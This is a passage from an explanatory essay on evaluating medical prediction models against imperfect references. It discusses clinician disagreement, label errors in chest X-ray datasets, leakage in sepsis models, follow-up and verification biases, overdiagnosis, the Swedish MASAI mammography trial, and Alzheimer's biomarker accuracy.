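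The DSM-5 field trials measured kappa for a selection of diagnoses. Seemüller lists 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes that level as "questionable".

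If two clinicians assess the same patients and each diagnoses depression in a fifth of them, a kappa of 0.28 means that the second clinician confirms only 42% of the first one's diagnoses. Chance alone would give 20%, and a kappa of 0.56 would give 65%. At a kappa of 0.28, a model as good as the second clinician would therefore have an apparent sensitivity of 42% against the first clinician's diagnoses. If a model scored 90%, evaluators should check whether it had access to that clinician's notes or prescriptions.

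Two clinicians who follow the same manual can agree on nearly every patient even if the manual groups several different illnesses under one name, so high agreement does not show that a diagnosis matches the patient's actual illness.

### Labels from codes and reports

Most large datasets take their labels from routine records instead of research visits. Billing codes are a common source, but hospitals enter them to get paid. A doctor who orders a test to rule out a disease may enter the code for that disease, and hospitals may not code a condition that does not affect the bill.

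Missing diagnosis codes are a greater problem. Evaluators often treat a patient without a code as healthy, but the patient may never have had the test, or may have been diagnosed at another hospital. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and only 60 of them have the code. A perfect model would flag all 100, and the evaluation would count 40 of them as false positives. People who frequently see doctors also collect more codes, so a model can raise its score by identifying frequent visitors. Testing a random sample of the patients without the code would show about how many cases the records miss.

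Labels from radiology reports raise the same difficulty, because radiologists do not list every absent finding. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray labels, counts unmentioned findings as negative and uncertain findings as positive.

The software that extracts the labels also makes obvious mistakes. Two of the largest public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, get their labels from a program that searches reports for phrases. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that the program labelled as pneumonia even though it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

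Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with about half of those in CheXpert. Agreement was 75–85% for "no finding", but only 15–45% for pneumonia and 15–40% for lung cancer. Agreement on lung cancer may be low partly because the standard labels for these collections include "lung lesion" but not lung cancer.

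To find the source of the errors, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original reports for images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In MIMIC-CXR, the report supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8, and neither in 5. These add up to 74, not the 71 given in the paper, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases. Most of the errors therefore arose when the program read the reports, and better software could remove them.

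The audit sampled equal numbers of images from each label, so its overall percentages do not apply to the collections as a whole, and it shows more about false labels than about missed findings. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

Even labels extracted perfectly from a report would differ from what the image shows. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists in Cambridge label 650 X-rays without the reports, and separately label the reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The report labels were negative for 59% of the findings marked as present on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings marked as positive in the reports.

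The radiologists agreed closely on what the reports said about consolidation, an airspace filled with fluid or other material, with a kappa of 0.94. But the kappa between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22. The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which helps distinguish consolidation from other kinds of shadow, while those who labelled the images did not. Two parts of the same report can also conflict. In a set of MIMIC-CXR reports, the labels from the "findings" and "impression" sections had an average kappa of 0.31.

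The choice of label also changed which model ranked first. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the best model against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the best model against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels. The rankings were stable for fluid around the lungs, which is easier to see without knowing the patient's history. Comparisons between models may still be reliable when a reference has random errors, but they are much less reliable when two references measure different things.

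### When a model learns the doctor's suspicion

Hospital records describe what doctors did as well as the condition of their patients. If a doctor suspects an infection, she orders tests and starts antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal definition of the disease. A model that receives those orders as input can predict the eventual diagnosis by detecting that the doctor already suspects it.

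Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the clearest example. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied a model that the health records company Epic supplied to many American hospitals. The model calculates a risk score every 20 minutes from inputs that include antibiotic prescriptions. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score in each of three periods.

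| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For the last row, the signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The model then did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert gave doctors almost no information.

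The middle row describes the usual way to test an early-warning system, and by that test the model would have seemed to give some useful warning. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and excluding only the scores that came after a blood culture order reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53.

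The model's reliance on doctors explains only part of the fall. Less information is also available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of the Epic model's fall might have happened even without its reliance on doctors' orders. The practical conclusion is the same, since neither model could identify sepsis before the doctors did.

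The timing of the reference is also a problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use for their labels. A model that predicted this label five hours in advance would appear to give early warning, but the warning would usually come after the time clinicians chose for antibiotics.

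Evaluators can guard against this by counting only predictions made before the first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues did. Removing treatments from the model's inputs also helps but may not be enough, because any test result left in the inputs shows that someone ordered the test.

### Diagnosis rates that differ between groups

If doctors miss a disease more often in some groups than in others, comparing a model's accuracy between those groups can be misleading. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A but 60% in group B, and never diagnose the disease in a healthy person. One model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, and its errors are unrelated to the doctors'. A second model reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly. Evaluators score both models against the recorded diagnoses.

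| Model | Group | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate in both groups | A | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| | B | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Copies the doctors | A | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| | B | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The first model treats the groups alike, but it appears to raise far more false alarms in group B. Many of those alarms correctly identify sick patients whom doctors missed. If an evaluator raised the model's threshold for group B to reduce these alarms, the model would miss more sick people in the group that doctors already serve worse. The second model appears perfectly fair, although it misses four times as many patients in group B as in group A.

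Real comparisons between groups rarely rule out this explanation. Rafferty and Rajan tested a chest X-ray model on CheXpert and found an AUC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. They attribute such gaps to the training data having fewer women and fewer people in some age groups. This may be part of the reason, but women made up 53% of PadChest, a Spanish collection, and the model still had a lower AUC for them, at 0.913 compared with 0.958 for men. People over 65 were the majority in PadChest, and the model also performed worse for them than for people aged 40 to 64.

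The same pattern could appear if the labels are less accurate, or the X-rays harder to read, for women or older people. An evaluator cannot tell these explanations apart from the scores, because the scores all come from the same labels. The evaluator would need to check the labels separately in each group, ideally including people with no diagnosis.

### Reproducing specialist practice

Some tools are only meant to do what a specialist does, and for these a specialist's diagnosis is the right target. For example, a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night may want to know what a radiologist would have written, and Fytas and colleagues recommend report labels for testing that. An evaluator can test whether the tool agrees with specialists without knowing the true state of the patient's lungs.

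The developer still has to decide which specialists' diagnoses the model should reproduce, and what those specialists may know about the patient. A single doctor's diagnosis is a poor target where doctors often disagree, as they do about depression, and a panel of experts may represent the profession better. Labels extracted by software count as a specialist's diagnosis only if someone has checked that they match what the specialist wrote.

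A model that exactly reproduced the specialists' diagnoses at the American research centres would also repeat their mistakes, missing 59% of people with Lewy bodies in the cortex. It could still help patients whose only alternative is a doctor with little experience of dementia, but its developer could not fairly call it a detector of Lewy body disease.

The reply does not work for sepsis, where the tool is meant to warn doctors of something they have not yet noticed. Nor does it justify using old labels when practice has changed. Vöglein and colleagues included no autopsies after 2017 so that their results would describe diagnosis before molecular biomarkers came into wider use. A model trained on diagnoses from that period would reproduce neurologists' judgments at the time, and its predictions might differ from a specialist's diagnoses today.

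## When can later outcomes show whether a prediction was right?

An evaluator can wait and see what happens to the patient instead of relying on a doctor's diagnosis. Follow-up is attractive because the outcome is usually independent of the model and often objective, as with a death or an operation. Other outcomes, such as progression to dementia, have these advantages only in part. Clinicians diagnose dementia themselves, often using the same kinds of memory tests as the prediction.

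Evaluators of breast cancer screening need follow-up data. Radiologists recall women with suspicious mammograms for further tests, which may include a biopsy. The other women are not tested further at that point, so any cancers they have can only be found later. An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Evaluators calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers.

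An interval cancer can occur even when the mammogram was read correctly. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 82 cases. Dense tissue may have hidden some of those tumours, and others may have grown after the screen. If a model does not flag these women, that is evidence against a claim that it identifies women who will soon have cancer, but not against a claim that it finds the cancers visible on a mammogram.

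### How long to wait

People with mild cognitive impairment have more trouble with memory or thinking than is normal for their age, but can still manage everyday life. Some develop dementia, often years later. In an invented example, a model flags 120 of 300 such people as having early Alzheimer's disease, and evaluators follow all 300 for six years.

| Follow-up | People with dementia | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
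|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45 | 36 | 80% | 67% | 30% |
| 6 years | 120 | 90 | 75% | 83% | 75% |

At two years, the model appears to have raised 84 false alarms. By six years, 54 of those 84 people have dementia and count as true positives, although the model's predictions have not changed.

The right follow-up period depends on what the model is meant to predict. If it is supposed to detect disease already in the brain, two years is too short, because the disease can take much longer than that to cause dementia. If a family wants to know whether a relative will need care within two years, a person the model flagged who develops dementia in the sixth year is a false positive. A longer follow-up also includes people whose illness began after the prediction, such as someone who develops dementia after a stroke in the fourth year. A model that detects early Alzheimer's disease could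 not have predicted that case, but the evaluation would count it as a miss.

Screening studies also differ in which later cancers they count. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) counted both interval cancers and cancers found in the next screening round two years later. A study that stops at interval cancers will leave out slow-growing tumours that the next round would find, so its sensitivity is not comparable with the sensitivity in that paper.

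### Patients who leave the study or die

Patients who leave a study before the evaluator learns their outcome are rarely a random sample. People whose memory is failing may stop coming to appointments. An evaluator who excludes them loses cases that the model predicted correctly, and one who assumes they stayed well counts those cases as false positives. Suppose that 20 of the 120 flagged people left before the sixth year and that 75 of the other 100 developed dementia. The positive predictive value among those who stayed is 75%, but the value for all 120 could be from 63% to 79%, depending on how many of the 20 developed dementia.

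National or regional registers reduce this problem because they record a diagnosis even if the patient never returns to the study. However, they can be slow. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) planned to wait six months after the two-year follow-up so that all the cancers would appear in the register.

Death from another cause raises a different problem, because the predicted event can no longer happen. Many cardiovascular risk models use survival analysis, which uses each person's data until they leave the study and assumes that their risk afterwards is the same as that of similar people who stayed. If the analysis treats people who die of other causes as having left the study, it estimates how many people would have a heart attack if nobody died of anything else.

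For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 elderly people die of other causes soon after the prediction, and 120 of the remaining 600 have a heart attack within ten years. The analysis would estimate the risk at 20%, although only 12% of the original group had a heart attack. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, newer risk scores such as SCORE2 and PREVENT account for such deaths and so avoid overestimating risk in older people.

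The 12% is the right figure for predicting who will have a heart attack, but it is less useful for testing whether a model detects diseased arteries, because a flagged patient who dies of pneumonia in the first year may well have had diseased arteries. Similarly, a person with Alzheimer's pathology may die before developing dementia, and then only an autopsy could show that the model was right.

### Biopsies for some patients and waiting for others

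*Differential verification* means using different reference procedures for different patients, often depending on the test result. In breast screening, women with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, while the rest have only follow-up.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer on the day of the screen. A model flags 300 women, including 70 of the 100 with cancer, and biopsies identify all 70. Of the 30 women whose cancer the model missed, 12 develop symptoms within two years. The other 18 have slow-growing tumours that nobody discovers in that time, so the evaluation counts them as healthy. The measured sensitivity is therefore 70 out of 82, or 85%, although the true value is 70%. The specificity hardly changes because 18 is a small fraction of almost 10,000 women.

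This bias favoured the model because the model's own flags led to the biopsies. It can also work against a model, as when evaluators run a new model on old mammograms. The radiologists who originally read those mammograms decided who had a biopsy. If the model flags a slow-growing tumour that they missed, there is no biopsy to confirm it, and the tumour may still be undetected after two years of follow-up. The evaluators would then count a correct detection as a false positive.

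Old mammograms also make it easy to mistake agreement with radiologists for an ability to find cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the model only on cancers that radiologists had already found. It may not have helped with interval cancers because many of them are invisible on the mammogram, in which case no model could do much better.

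*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the PIOPED study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which could easily miss a small clot that dissolved without treatment.

Some studies assume the outcome when nobody checked it. *Accuracy of colposcopy to triage HPV-positive women in cervical cancer screening* includes three studies in which some or all women with a normal examination of the cervix had neither a biopsy nor a follow-up visit. The review counted women as disease-free if they had no biopsy because the examination was normal and nobody suspected a lesion. This also introduces incorporation bias.

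Researchers often have good reasons to check some patients differently from others. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease in children. Children at high risk had an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the bowel with a camera. The others had a year of follow-up instead, because it would be unethical to put a child through an endoscopy when serious disease is unlikely. The researchers accept that they may miss some cases with follow-up, but point out that it can also reveal mild disease that an endoscopy at the start would have missed.

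If the better check is safe enough, evaluators can give it to a random sample of unflagged patients to estimate how many cases were missed, as they can for missing diagnosis codes. This works poorly for rare diseases. In the example above, 30 of the 9,700 unflagged women have cancer, so even if MRI never missed a case, scanning 1,000 of these women would find about three, too few for a precise estimate.

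### When the prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose a model flags 100 people who each have a 40% risk of a heart attack, and their doctors prescribe drugs that halve the risk. About 20 of them have a heart attack instead of 40, and the model's positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. An evaluator would count about 80 false positives, although about 20 of those people avoided a heart attack because of the warning.

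A prediction can also lead doctors to act in a way that makes it come true, which is called a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient will not recover, the patient's death will appear to confirm the prediction.

A model can harm patients without becoming any less accurate, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). They imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms, and wants to spare patients who would gain little from it. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The centre then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,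 so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 50 in the fast-growing group survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival would be the same in the slow-growing group but would fall to 30 patients in the fast-growing group. After the change of policy, the AUC rises to 0.70 because survival differs more between the groups. The model therefore appears to have improved, even though 20 more patients have died.

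Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the AUC means harm. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Before the model | The model directs treatment to | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had treatment | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
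| Everyone had treatment | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody had treatment | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone had treatment | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The heart attack example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC had fallen would therefore abandon some models that were helping its patients. Real treatment policies are rarely as uniform as the table assumes, so the table is safer as a warning than as a test for harm. The danger still seems plausible. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also note that doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who are likely to do badly.

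Calibration is more informative here. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive after the change, so comparing the two figures would reveal the mismatch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed any patient's chances. It either left treatment as it was or changed it only where treatment has no effect. However, poor calibration does not show that the model caused the change in survival, since the hospital may have started to admit sicker patients.

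For these reasons, they recommend judging such a model by its effect on patients, ideally in a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others.

### Cancers that would never have caused illness

Treatment also makes it impossible to check whether a diagnosis mattered, because once a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done if left alone. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else before noticing them. Finding such a tumour is called *overdiagnosis*. The pathologist is right that the cells are cancerous, but the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis and may undergo surgery or radiotherapy because of it.

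In 2019 the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning could make overdiagnosis worse (summarised in Riboldi, 2020, *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*). Developers train a model on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", and test it against similar labels. But pathologists have no single correct definition of cancer, and some abnormalities they label as cancer will never cause symptoms or death. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly will reproduce the overdiagnosis in them. Because software is quick and cheap, doctors may examine more tissue from more people and find more of these harmless cancers.

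Adamson and Welch suggest having a diverse panel of pathologists label the images, with a third category for cases on which they disagree. Doctors could then look more closely at the uncertain cases and perhaps treat them less aggressively. This would be useful, but it addresses only part of the problem, because pathologists can all agree that a tumour is cancer even if it would never have harmed the patient. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, Adamson and Welch concede that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem".

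Overdiagnosis raises a model's measured accuracy because each overdiagnosed cancer it finds counts as a true positive. Nobody can identify these cases individually, so researchers estimate their number by comparing populations. Adamson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 60% of melanomas in white Americans were overdiagnosed. As Adamson told Dermatology Times, the estimate depends on Black Americans being a suitable baseline. If it is even roughly right, a model could score very well against pathologists' melanoma diagnoses while most of the cancers it found were harmless.

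### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the largest test of AI in this section. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported or standard reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

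The radiologists made the final decisions and often overruled the software. They were told to recall women in about the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was obviously a false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The trial therefore measures how well radiologists screen with the system's help, not how accurate the system is by itself. Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening, which they confirmed from pathology reports. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of follow-up.

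| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% reduction in readings is a simple count and needs no reference standard. It supports the claim that the system saves radiologists work.

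The detection rates support the claim that AI-supported reading finds more cancers that a pathologist will confirm. The increase was 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false positives were almost equal in the two groups (772 and 765). These figures do not show whether finding the additional cancers helped the women who had them.

The interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, which here meant ruling out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly does so. This supports the claim that radiologists can read far fewer mammograms without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI support reduces them. By a rough calculation, a trial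 would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. The reported rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. Screening found another 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, for totals of 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The group without AI support probably had dozens of cancers that were still undetected after two years. If it also had 420, standard reading found only 62% of them, and differential verification inflated the reported sensitivity of 73.8%.

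On this interpretation, the sensitivities understate how much better AI-supported reading is at finding cancer of any kind. They are weaker evidence of whether it finds more of the cancers that would cause harm. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, or about 33 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some would have caused illness later, and finding them early may have helped, but others may have been overdiagnosed.

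The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. AI-supported reading did not find more low-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. It also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade, which tend to grow slowly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the results as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features are weak evidence against overdiagnosis, since a tumour that will never cause illness is also likely to be small and confined to the breast.

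The trial's results do not show that AI improves the outcomes of patients with breast cancer, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described it as the first trial to show this. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

Longer follow-up could show how many of the additional cancers would have caused illness. If they were early versions of such cancers, the standard group should gradually catch up in total diagnoses and have more advanced cancers in the meantime. If they were overdiagnosed, the gap in diagnoses should persist. This comparison works only while the standard group still has its mammograms read without AI, because switching to AI-supported reading would find that group's harmless cancers too and close the gap.

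## When does an independent biomarker provide a better check?

Follow-up can take years, and treatment may change the outcome in the meantime. A biomarker avoids both problems because evaluators can measure it around the time of the prediction. It can also give them evidence that neither the model nor the diagnosing clinician produced.

An amyloid PET scan is an independent check on a model that reads MRI scans, but not on a model that reads the PET scan itself. *Classification of 18F-Flutemetamol scans in cognitively normal older adults using machine learning* describes a program that agreed with the visual readings of amyloid PET scans in every case. This agreement shows that the program reproduces the visual readings, including any errors in them.

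The same paper reports that, in 106 people who had a scan near the end of life, the majority reading had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90% for the plaques that pathologists later found. If evaluators used such readings to test a model that predicts the pathology perfectly, in a group where two-thirds have the disease, the model would have an apparent sensitivity of 95% and an apparent specificity of 83%. A perfect model would score only 79% and 61% against the clinical diagnoses from American research centres. The comparison is rough because the two autopsy studies defined the pathology differently, but PET is clearly the better reference.

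### How well the Alzheimer's biomarkers agree

Doctors can also look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in spinal fluid, where one form of amyloid falls and phosphorylated tau rises as the disease develops. Since 2025, American doctors have had approved blood tests. Most measure p-tau217, a form of tau with a phosphate group at position 217.

*Detection of Alzheimer Neuropathology in Alzheimer and Non-Alzheimer Clinical Syndromes* (VandeVrede, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared blood p-tau217 with autopsy findings. *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* (Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared it with spinal fluid measurements in patients from Sweden, Spain and Italy. The review *Cutting through the noise* reports figures comparing blood and spinal fluid measurements with PET.

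| Biomarker | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | Autopsy, 106 people | Sensitivity 91%, specificity 90% |
| Blood p-tau217 | Autopsy, 349 people | AUC 0.95 |
| Blood p-tau217 | Mostly spinal fluid, 1,767 people | AUC 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Blood p-tau217 | PET | AUC 0.91 |
| Spinal-fluid p-tau217 | PET | AUC 0.94 |

Two biomarkers can agree partly because they share a source of error. Palmqvist and colleagues defined the disease by a ratio of amyloid to phosphorylated tau in spinal fluid, so both the blood test and its reference depended on tau. They repeated the analysis with a spinal-fluid ratio that uses only amyloid and got very similar results, so a shared error from tau is unlikely to explain the agreement.

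### Why a biomarker can be wrong

A biomarker can mislabel a patient because of noise in the assay, the choice of cut-off, biological variation over time, or an imperfect match between the marker and the disease.

Assay noise is the variation that appears when a laboratory measures the same sample twice. In *Analytical and clinical validation of the Lumipulse G plasma p‐tau217 assay*, researchers measured 37 blood samples twice and sorted each result into a low, intermediate or high risk group. Only one sample changed group, falling from 0.23 to 0.20 picograms per millilitre and crossing the cut-off at 0.22. Noise of this size matters only for people whose results are close to a cut-off.

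The cut-off can matter much more. *Comparison of amyloid PET measured in Centiloid units with neuropathological findings* reports that about 20 centiloids was the best threshold for detecting moderate or frequent plaques. The best threshold was about 47 for detecting an intermediate or high level of Alzheimer's pathology, a grade that also depends on tangles. A person who measures 35 is therefore positive by the first threshold but negative by the second. The study had only about 50 patients, so neither figure is precise.

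Classifying brains at autopsy also requires a cut-off. In *Post-mortem histopathology underlying β-amyloid PET imaging*, two methods of scoring plaques gave different results for 15 of 106 brains, all of them close to the boundary between sparse and moderate plaques.

Cut-offs for blood tests do not transfer reliably from one group of patients to another. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* used one assay in two groups at a Chinese memory clinic and set the cut-offs by the same rule. The lower and upper cut-offs were 1.54 and 3.94 in one group, and 2.77 and 4.66 in the other. A patient with a level of 2.5 would be intermediate by the first pair and negative by the second. Evaluators can check how much this matters by recalculating a model's score at several cut-offs. *Performance of a fully automated plasma tau phosphorylated at threonine 217 immunoassay*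 did this for a blood test, raising the PET cut-off from 15 to 50 centiloids in steps.

Biomarker levels fluctuate daily and also change as the disease slowly progresses. In *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels and 5‐year transition of risk status*, 3.6% of a group of Swedish 70-year-olds had high-risk levels, and 7.0% had them five to seven years later. A blood sample taken several years before or after a brain scan will therefore give some people the wrong label for the day of the scan.

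Even a perfectly measured marker does not match the disease exactly. Palmqvist and colleagues found that chronic kidney disease raises p-tau217 whether or not the patient has Alzheimer's pathology. Some apparent PET errors depend on which plaques the pathologist counts. The usual scoring covers only neuritic plaques, which contain damaged nerve fibres. *Infrequent false positive [18F]flutemetamol PET signal is resolved by combined histological assessment* attributes the few false positives to diffuse plaques, which that scoring leaves out.

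A biomarker also cannot show whether the disease it detects is causing the patient's symptoms. VandeVrede and colleagues studied 198 people whose symptoms suggested frontotemporal degeneration, a group of brain diseases distinct from Alzheimer's. Autopsies found Alzheimer's pathology in 45 of them, but in 30 of those 45 the pathologist judged that another disease was the main cause of the symptoms. If a model had correctly predicted a positive Alzheimer's biomarker for those 30 people, a doctor who took the prediction as a diagnosis would still have been mostly wrong about what was causing their symptoms.

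### How noise weakens a correlation

Some models predict the level of a biomarker instead of a yes or no, and evaluators then often report a correlation. Random noise makes this correlation smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its values that reflects real differences between people. For example, *Cutting through the noise* cites a correlation of 0.64 between p-tau217 in the blood during life and the density of tangles at autopsy. Suppose that the blood test has a reliability of 0.90 and the tangle count 0.80. The square root of 0.90 × 0.80 is 0.85, so the true correlation would be 0.64/0.85, or about 0.75. Even a blood marker that tracked tangles perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.85. (The formula is for ordinary linear correlations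 and the 0.64 is a rank correlation, so the result is approximate.)

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it depends heavily on the reliabilities. The two runs of the Lumipulse assay had a correlation of 0.99, but both used the same blood samples, so this figure doesn't include day-to-day variation within a person. An evaluator who used 0.99 as the reliability would correct too little. Reliability is also lower in a group of similar people, because the real differences are smaller but the noise is the same. The formula removes only random noise, so if kidney disease raises p-tau217, the corrected correlation will still be below 1.

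### How a grey zone raises reported accuracy

Many blood tests have two cut-offs. Patients above the upper one are positive, those below the lower one are negative, and those in between are in a "grey zone" and need a PET scan or a spinal-fluid test. This is a sensible way to treat patients, but studies usually leave grey-zone patients out when they calculate accuracy, which makes the test look more accurate.

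In Swedish primary care, Palmqvist and colleagues found that a single cut-off classified 85% of patients correctly. With two cut-offs the accuracy was 92%, and 16% of patients were in the grey zone. For every 1,000 patients, these percentages imply the following:

| Patients | Number | Correct with the single cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the grey zone | 840 | 773 | 92% |
| In the grey zone | 160 | 77 | 48% |
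| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The single cut-off lies between the other two, so it gives the same results for the 840 patients outside the grey zone. Using two cut-offs improves accuracy only by leaving out the other 160 patients, for whom the single cut-off did no better than chance. At the memory clinic in Malmö, leaving out 17% of patients raised accuracy from 89% to 93%, but the single cut-off had been right for about 70% of those left out. Across all the primary care patients, the two cut-offs classified 77% correctly and 7% incorrectly, and left 16% unclassified.

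Leaving out the grey zone can also hide differences between groups. With one cut-off, accuracy was 91% in patients under 73 and 83% in those aged 80 or over. With two cut-offs, the difference was no longer significant, but about a fifth of the oldest patients were in the grey zone.

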